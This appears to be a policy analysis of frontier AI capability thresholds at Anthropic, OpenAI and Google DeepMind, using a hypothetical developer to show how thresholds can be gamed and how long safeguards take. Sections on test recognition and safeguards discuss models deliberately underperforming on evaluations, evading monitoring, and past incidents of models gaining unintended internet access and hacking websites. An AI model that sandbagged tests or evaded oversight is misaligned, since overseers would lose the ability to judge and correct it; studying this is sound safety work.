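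Weak elicitation has no downside for the developer and even saves work. Training the model to refuse is riskier, since it may make the model worse at legitimate engineering. In both cases, an outsider can check whether a model that fails Wexcombe's test tops public benchmarks for network engineering, a mismatch that would justify further examination. The Midas Project made a similar comparison in its complaint about OpenAI. An evaluator could also write new tasks to the same specification and see whether the model does much better on them.

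Inflated scores are sometimes easier to spot than deflated ones. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a score much above 93% would imply cheating, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But if a model scores 40%, the score alone doesn't show whether the model is weak or its developer tested it badly.

### Role thresholds

A company can stay below a role threshold by keeping a few people in the job. Suppose Wexcombe's model can do everything its 100 researchers do. The company dismisses 95 of them and pays the other five $2 million a year each to approve the model's experiments. Even if the five approve everything without reading it, Wexcombe can still say that people choose the experiments, and it saves money if the safeguards would cost $50 million.

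An outsider might notice the fall in staff numbers or job advertisements. An evaluator inside the company could ask how often the five people who approve the model's proposals reject one. If they reject only one in a thousand, their approval is a formality.

When the evidence is a staff survey, the company also chooses whom to ask, which answer options to offer and whose answers to question. These choices take almost no effort, and outsiders will find them only if they see the questionnaire, as METR did with Anthropic's. It is harder for a model to distort the results, because it would have to underperform for months while staff were trying to get the most out of it.

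### Acceleration thresholds

The baseline is the easiest part of an acceleration threshold to adjust. The public capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If an index rose by 8 points a year before such a change and 15 points a year after it, and Wexcombe's models now gain 24 points a year, their pace is three times the older one but only 1.6 times the newer one. A company whose threshold is a doubling of the pace could therefore meet or avoid it by choosing the baseline period. This is easy to do but also easy to detect, because anyone with the scores and dates can redo the calculation.

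A general capability index can also miss gains in research skills. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, but it was much better at diagnosing research problems. thezvi guesses that Anthropic hadn't given it many general skills because it was meant for internal use. If so, Anthropic wasn't gaming the index, but a company could hide an acceleration by building research models that score modestly on a general index, and outsiders would have to see internal tests to notice.

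A company can also delay a conclusion by asking to see one more model generation first. Delay normally carries little risk for the company, but it became riskier for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when investors could have sued over an outdated filing.

### Economic thresholds

No developer can fake national output, and estimating GDP doesn't involve a test that a model could detect. A company's own figures are easier to manipulate. If Wexcombe is about to end the year with $510 million in revenue, it can deliver a $15 million contract in January instead of December and finish at $495 million, which keeps it outside the main duties of California's law for another year. It would get the money a few weeks later. However, its accounts would show the extra revenue in January, and a fast-growing company could do this only once or twice.

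Economists disagree widely about how much AI contributes to productivity, so a developer could game a threshold on that contribution by commissioning an estimate from one who thinks it is close to zero. Critics could dispute the estimate using the same public data, but the argument might take years.

Economic thresholds are the most vulnerable to revision by the people who wrote them. Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned their profit-based definition of AGI. New York replaced its spending test with a revenue test before the law took effect, though changing a statute at least requires a public vote.

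### A shared limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that all developers could use. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wanted "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to pass until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up. They suggested using Pachocki's measure to set these limits. Each limit would be a capability threshold for the whole industry.

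Developers first train a language model to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. This stage is called pretraining. To measure perplexity, they give the model N tokens of text it hasn't seen and record pᵢ, the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also known as pretraining loss, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the loss is ln(64)/4, or about 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

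*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has kept working as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss is also probably harder for a model to game, since a model that has only been pretrained is just predicting the next token.

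### Kaplan's objections

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives most of the figures below, and Lorica the comparison of GPT-4o with o3:

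| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

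Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. If Wexcombe multiplied all its model's probabilities by 0.9 and assigned the remaining tenth to a nonsense token, the loss would rise by −log(0.9), or about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then score 0.785 and appear to be well short of a limit at 0.70. Deleting the nonsense token would restore the original model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the more extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable.

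Even honest developers can get figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. If another developer split the example sentence into six tokens and its model gave the whole sentence the same probability of 1/64, the loss would fall from 1.04 to 0.69 even though the model predicted no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

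Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers would respond to the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A company could therefore obey the limit and build a more dangerous model than it would have built otherwise.

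### Answers to Kaplan

Lorica broadly agrees with Kaplan. The best answers come from Larsen and colleagues, who addressed much the same objections two days before Kaplan wrote. They think a limit that ignores later training is incomplete but not harmful, and that auditors would probably notice gross manipulation, after which developers could tighten the rule. They admit that auditors might find it unclear what counts as gaming, for example if a company replaced next-token prediction with a different training objective.

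They concede it is plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher without further pretraining, and that this researcher could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, or unused progress that builds up. If Wexcombe held at 0.70 for a year while its methods improved enough to reach 0.60, it could jump there soon after the limit was lifted, and a thief could do so sooner. They still favour the limit because it gives more time, but would prefer to restrict work on better algorithms too. Zach Stein-Perlman, who called perplexity "very Goodhartable" in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computing power. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, unless a developer sabotages its score on purpose.

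Kaplan's figures are a convincing case against setting limits on loss alone. But Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses and had asked for other measurements. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two differ mainly on how much importance to give loss. Kaplan's extra measures bring back the problems of elicitation and of models that recognise tests.

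### Models that recognise tests

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase further as loss falls. A model can suspect a test without underperforming on it. If it were just as suspicious during its ordinary work, the suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from that work.

Even so, testers learn little about how a model acts unobserved if it nearly always thinks someone may be observing. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. It argued that awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. thezvi thinks awareness could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, because such a model has the most reason to hide how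 it would otherwise act.

Test recognition mainly damages findings that a model has not met a threshold. A model can't break into Wexcombe's replica plant by pretending to be able to, so a success still counts, provided that it didn't exploit a flaw in the marking. A failure is worth less. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that the model can take over a plant. A capable model that tries will pass the test 95% of the time, and an incapable one never will. If the model always tries, a failure lowers the chance that it is capable to about 2%. If a capable model would hold back half the time, it fails 52.5% of the time, and the chance after a failure is

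(0.3 × 0.525) / (0.3 × 0.525 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

An 18% chance that a model has a dangerous ability is a poor basis for concluding that it hasn't met the threshold. Nobody knows how often a current model with such an ability would hold back in a test, and the rate may be close to zero.

A model that deliberately underperforms risks being caught and retrained. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the company would probably detect conscious underperformance over time, but is less sure it would detect a model that is merely unmotivated. Anthropic has a mixed record of noticing problems. According to thezvi, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a later review.

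### Rewriting the threshold

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still takes companies' thresholds seriously but no longer expects companies to apply them as written. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it, and he expects an obviously risky model to be treated as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good release decisions this way. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because companies in a rush to release will find rationalisations, and the point of an if-then commitment is to decide the response in advance.

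Anthropic says it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". This is believable, because a month earlier the company had written that many models already met the old wording if read literally. It is also the situation Mowshowitz describes. The old wording was poor and models already met it, and an outsider can't tell which of those facts led the company to revise it.

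Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and another four between February and May 2026. Some of the earlier changes relaxed requirements other than the thresholds. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed elicitation. In May 2025 it widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop. It first applied that standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company therefore relaxed the testing rule just after missing a deadline and the security rule just before it had to comply, although longer intervals may well produce better tests and state-backed insiders are very hard to stop.

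A company that rewrites its rules loses some credibility, and in California it must publish a justification. Mowshowitz accepts that if companies could never loosen a rule, they would write only lenient ones. But he would set a much higher bar for changes, especially those made in response to a pending event.

### Remedies

Hidden tests stop a developer from training on the tasks. But a developer that runs the tests itself can still use weak elicitation, and a model may recognise the style of a test it has never seen. The tasks also need replacing, because they can leak each time someone runs them on a company's computers.

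Outside evaluators are a better safeguard against weak elicitation because they have no product launch to protect. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. This training might also bring out abilities the model itself is holding back. Auditors need deep access to do this, and companies grant it on their own terms, as METR's redacted reports on Anthropic showed.

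Using several indicators makes gaming harder, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose a policy has three indicators, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Safeguards begin when | Indicators a developer must suppress | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three are met | One | 0.1% |
| At least two are met | Two | 2.8% |
| Any one is met | Three | 27.1% |

Requiring all three indicators is the easiest rule to game, although it may sound the most rigorous. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise in this example, but its advantage shrinks if one trick affects every indicator, such as having a model underperform on all tests.

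Public change logs let readers see when a policy has been rewritten. Anthropic's log gives dates and reasons, and links to marked-up comparisons for its smaller 2026 revisions, though not for the complete rewrite in February. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also keeps the original wording of the company's former safety goals. For instance, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for testing its defences with a target date of January 1, 2027, and it reported completing it on October 6. Readers can check the result against the original goal instead of a later, easier one.

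A change log contains only the reason a company chooses to give for rewording a threshold, and unpublished test results may have prompted the change. The company could address this by judging every model already in training under both the old and new wording and publishing both judgments. Readers could then see whether the rewording changed the outcome.

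## When each kind of threshold activates safeguards

A threshold that nobody games can still activate safeguards too late. A model gains the ability, an indicator shows it, the company makes a determination, and only then may anyone start to build the protections. The time without them is

unprotected time = measuring + deciding + building − head start

Measuring lasts from when a model gains an ability until an indicator shows it. Deciding lasts from then until the developer determines that the model has reached the threshold. Building lasts from when work on the safeguards starts until they are working. The head start is how long before the determination that work started.

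### Which delay is longest

Suppose Wexcombe needs six months to build its safeguards and has no head start. The other numbers here are guesses, meant only as an illustration:

| Threshold | Measuring | Deciding | Building | Months without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Role | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Acceleration | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Economic | 24 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

With a task threshold, building the safeguards takes most of the time, because testers can score a model within weeks. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can carry out certain attacks, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6, after a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule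 out this level for its Astra model. The safeguards took longer to put in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported twelve days later that many research workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

A role threshold is slow mainly because people have to decide whether the model has met it. Some of Wexcombe's researchers may believe that the model could replace a colleague long before the chief executive agrees, and no test score will settle the disagreement. An acceleration threshold takes a long time to measure because the pace of progress is only visible across several models. The table allows twelve months because Wexcombe averages its progress over a year. Economic thresholds take longest because employers have to adopt the technology before statisticians can measure any effect.

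Building safeguards may take longer than six months. Anthropic was already developing its next level of protections in October 2024 and didn't activate them until May 2025.

### Thresholds at 40 and 167 hours

METR put the best public models' time horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will reach 40 hours (a working week) and 167 hours (a working month) after

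3.6 × log₂(40 / 27) ≈ 2.0 months

3.6 × log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 9.5 months

If Wexcombe had started work in November on its safeguards, which take six months, they would have been ready four months after a model reached the 40-hour threshold, when the horizon was about 86 hours. If it had waited for a model to reach 40 hours before starting, the horizon would have been 127 hours by the time it finished. With the 167-hour threshold, Wexcombe could have waited three and a half months from November, until the horizon reached about 53 hours, and still finished on time.

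These dates are much less certain than they look, because a systematic error in the human task times could put the true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At 62 hours, models would have passed the 40-hour threshold two months before METR published its figures, while at 12 hours they would still be six months away from it. The 167-hour threshold could be as little as five months away, which is too soon for safeguards that take six months to put in place, even if work began at once.

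### Confirming a doubled pace

Suppose Wexcombe's rate of progress doubles on January 1, and the company is willing to act on six months of data instead of twelve. By July 1 it has confirmed the doubling, and its models have made a year's progress at the old rate. It then takes two months to decide and six to build the safeguards, during which the models make another sixteen months' progress. By the time the safeguards work, the models have advanced 28 months at the old rate, and engineers may have designed the safeguards for much weaker models.

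Wexcombe could use even less data, but it would have more false alarms. If its models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, they gain 7.5 points in six months. One unusually good release that adds five extra points would raise the six-month gain to 12.5, about 1.7 times the normal rate. Over a full year, the same release would raise the gain from 15 to 20, only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

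### The burden of proof

A company also has to decide how sure it must be that a model has met a threshold before it activates safeguards. It can act when it can't rule this out, when this is more likely than not, or only when someone has shown it.

The choice can matter as much as where the threshold is. Suppose Wexcombe's threshold is 167 hours, and its measurements come within a factor of two of the true horizon about two-thirds of the time. Treat a 10% chance of crossing as the point at which Wexcombe can no longer rule it out, and 90% as proof. If errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Wexcombe acts at these points:

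| Wexcombe acts when crossing is | Measured horizon | Compared with the middle standard |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to rule out (10%) | 69 hours | 4.6 months earlier |
| More likely than not (50%) | 167 hours | |
| Shown (90%) | 406 hours | 4.6 months later |

The most and least cautious standards are more than nine months apart, which is longer than Wexcombe needs to build its safeguards. Halving Wexcombe's typical measurement error, measured in doublings, would halve that gap.

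In May 2025, Anthropic used the most cautious of these standards. To keep a model on its existing safeguards, the company had to map the likely threats and provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from the model, and forecast how the model's scores might rise before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for a substantial period before any model was demonstrably close to a threshold.

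Anthropic's July 2026 policy reverses the burden for automated research. The company has to determine that the threshold is met, without anyone having to show that it isn't. The acceleration test also mixes standards, since Anthropic has to observe or expect a doubled pace, but it need only be plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

OpenAI's framework doesn't set a fixed burden of proof. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" on the available evidence, so the company can require less evidence to activate safeguards for one model than for another.

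### The precautionary activations of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* stated that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The model would need them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In a trial of bioweapons planning, Opus 4 came in just under the company's limit, which is weak evidence that it was well below the threshold.

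Under the previous level, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. The new level's safeguards were meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes an added filter and a limit on outbound traffic that makes it harder to copy all the weights unnoticed.

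OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) couldn't say for sure that the model had this ability, but thought releasing it without protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

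Those protections included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI's fuller list, which adds classifiers that are always on and monitors that check the model's reasoning. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent* noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether its High-level security controls were in place, and argued that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that they were. Outsiders therefore knew much more about OpenAI's safeguards against misuse than about its protections against theft of the model.

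Both companies were able to be cautious because they had started preparing safeguards early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began the work when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require it, because it expected later models might. OpenAI had outlined its preparations in June, a month before the launch. A company without safeguards ready would face months of delay if it treated a model as dangerous on uncertain evidence, so it would have a strong reason to ask for more proof.

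The Astra case shows roughly how much earlier the cautious standard can activate safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its security in early August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on September 3 that it had. Waiting for that announcement would have delayed the stronger security by about four weeks, though OpenAI might have confirmed the result sooner if it had needed to.

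### Margins and testing intervals

A safety margin has to cover both the time between tests and the time needed to build safeguards. If horizons double every 3.6 months, Wexcombe can calculate its warning level from

warning level = threshold × 2^(−(interval + building time) / 3.6)

If the threshold is 167 hours and safeguards take six months to build, Wexcombe's warning level is 43 hours with monthly testing, 30 hours with testing every three months and 17 hours with testing every six. The best public models passed 17 hours well before November 2026, so a company that tests twice a year should already have started building, while one that tests monthly could still wait a little.

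Testing at fixed calendar intervals becomes less protective when progress speeds up. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this by requiring thorough tests after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If the pace doubles, the fourfold rise takes 3.8 months, and the tests happen sooner even if no one notices the acceleration.

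The 2026 policy instead requires a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe models as they were up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the information in the last one could be seven months old. At METR's latest rate, horizons would have grown almost fourfold in that time. The policy partly compensates for this delay by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

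Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which should go off if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or change the alert if progress makes its safety buffer too small. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind can also update an alert after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. This is sensible after a false alarm, but doing it after every alert would leave a company with no safety buffer.

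### Earlier thresholds and forecasts

A company can use an easier threshold to start preparing for a harder one. OpenAI set its High level for self-improvement partly so that it would have made significant progress on safety research and security before any model reached Critical. Anthropic's old checkpoint, based on software tasks of two to eight hours, had a similar purpose. By the time models reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met or nearly met its ASL-3 security standard, and it would then begin testing for the full research thresholds.

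In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. One covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control. When a model reaches this level, the company regularly assesses its risks, including those from internal use. This could give a warning about misbehaving models before AI has sped up any research.

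A forecast lets a company act without waiting for measurements, so it helps most where measuring is slow, as in Anthropic's November 2026 determination. OpenAI's framework requires the company to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. Google DeepMind defines its acceleration level as the point when AI "has been used" to accelerate development. Read literally, this wording means the company has to wait until the speed-up has happened, although an alert could come earlier.

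### The cost of acting too early

OpenAI's response to Astra shows how much of a burden safeguards can be. The finding about Astra and an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI later found that Astra did meet the Critical level, but a false alarm would have imposed much the same burden.

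A simple calculation shows when that price is worth paying. If safeguards cost C, and going without them when they are needed would cause expected harm H, a company should act once the probability p of having crossed the threshold satisfies

p > C / H

Suppose Wexcombe's safeguards cost $50 million. If the harm they would prevent is $1 billion, Wexcombe should act when the chance of that harm reaches 5%. If the harm is only $100 million, it should wait until the chance reaches 50%. Catastrophic risks therefore justify a cautious burden of proof, but minor ones may not. A company that counts only its own losses will wait too long, because most of the harm from an attack on a water plant would fall on other people.

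Safeguards also draw on the same limited staff. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research by four and a half months to work on a long list of ordinary improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. If an early threshold had required it to finish the research on time, its overall security might have been worse.

Companies sometimes find they have set a threshold too low. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024, the company decided that the level of this ability it had first considered didn't need those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation.

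### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because a company that paused while others continued might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. For automated research, the two lists differ a great deal:

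| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Complete ambitious security research projects | Show that theft won't help even attackers backed by leading states to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Keep central records of critical AI development and have AI search them for problems | Show that even malicious staff with full access, including the chief executive, would gain little help |
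| Dangerous goals | Assess models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | Show that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, using very high standards of evidence |
| Jailbreaks | Find more of them than outside bounty hunters do | Show that well-resourced teams are unlikely to succeed reliably |

Anthropic's plan mostly lists work to do rather than the results it would need to demonstrate to meet the recommendations. The company could complete everything in the middle column and still be unable to show that its models are safe from theft by a foreign government. The recommendation on theft would probably require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and RAND considers the fifth impossible today.

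Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor that can't make that argument, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

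The plan also requires Anthropic to have at least one external reviewer when a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the research threshold. This definition applies more naturally to a model that could replace the staff than to the doubled pace across several models that Anthropic determined in November.

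Anthropic's public safety roadmap shows how long the building stage can last. As of October 19, the company thought its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It had already built an automated system that matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons with its bug bounties, but its central records were due on January 1, 2027, and its broad security improvements on July 1.

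Anthropic determined on November 10 that it had met the threshold, about seven weeks before the date for the records and almost eight months before the date for the security improvements. At double the normal pace, models would make more than fifteen months of normal progress in those eight months. The gap may matter less than this suggests, because the company was relying on a forecast and the most dangerous models may not exist yet, but it is still a long time to wait for protection against theft.

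### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only security controls. Its High level for cybersecurity also requires protections against misuse and, when models are used internally at large scale, protections against misaligned models. The same security standard applies to the High level for biology, where OpenAI has treated models as High since July 2025. OpenAI should therefore already have had the required controls when it determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High level for self-improvement, and the determination may have changed very little in practice.

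The halt at OpenAI's Critical level lasts until the company specifies adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the April 2025 version, noted that the company hadn't yet worked out what these would be. The halt could be short, since specifying safeguards can be much faster than building them, but the framework also requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues.

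Google DeepMind recommends the third of RAND's security levels for its acceleration threshold and the fourth for its automation threshold. It stresses that the whole field would have to adopt the fourth. The company can also decide that weaker security is adequate, for example if that security matches what other developers use for similar models. Before releasing a model that has reached either threshold, or using it internally in high-risk ways, the company must review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It can continue development without one.

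| Threshold | Main safeguards | Can development continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Its own plan | Yes, except in the two situations where it promises to delay |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified in the 2025 framework | Not until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | RAND level 3 or security it judges adequate, and a safety case for risky uses | Yes, if security is adequate |
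| Google DeepMind, automation | RAND level 4 or security it judges adequate, and a safety case for risky uses | Yes, if security is adequate |

OpenAI's policy prescribes the strictest response, but its Critical level is the hardest to reach. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, comes much earlier and requires a less strict response.

OpenAI may soon depend less on thresholds to activate safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI makes this a rule, its researchers will have to justify each run whether or not anyone has determined that a model met a threshold, so a late determination will do less damage.
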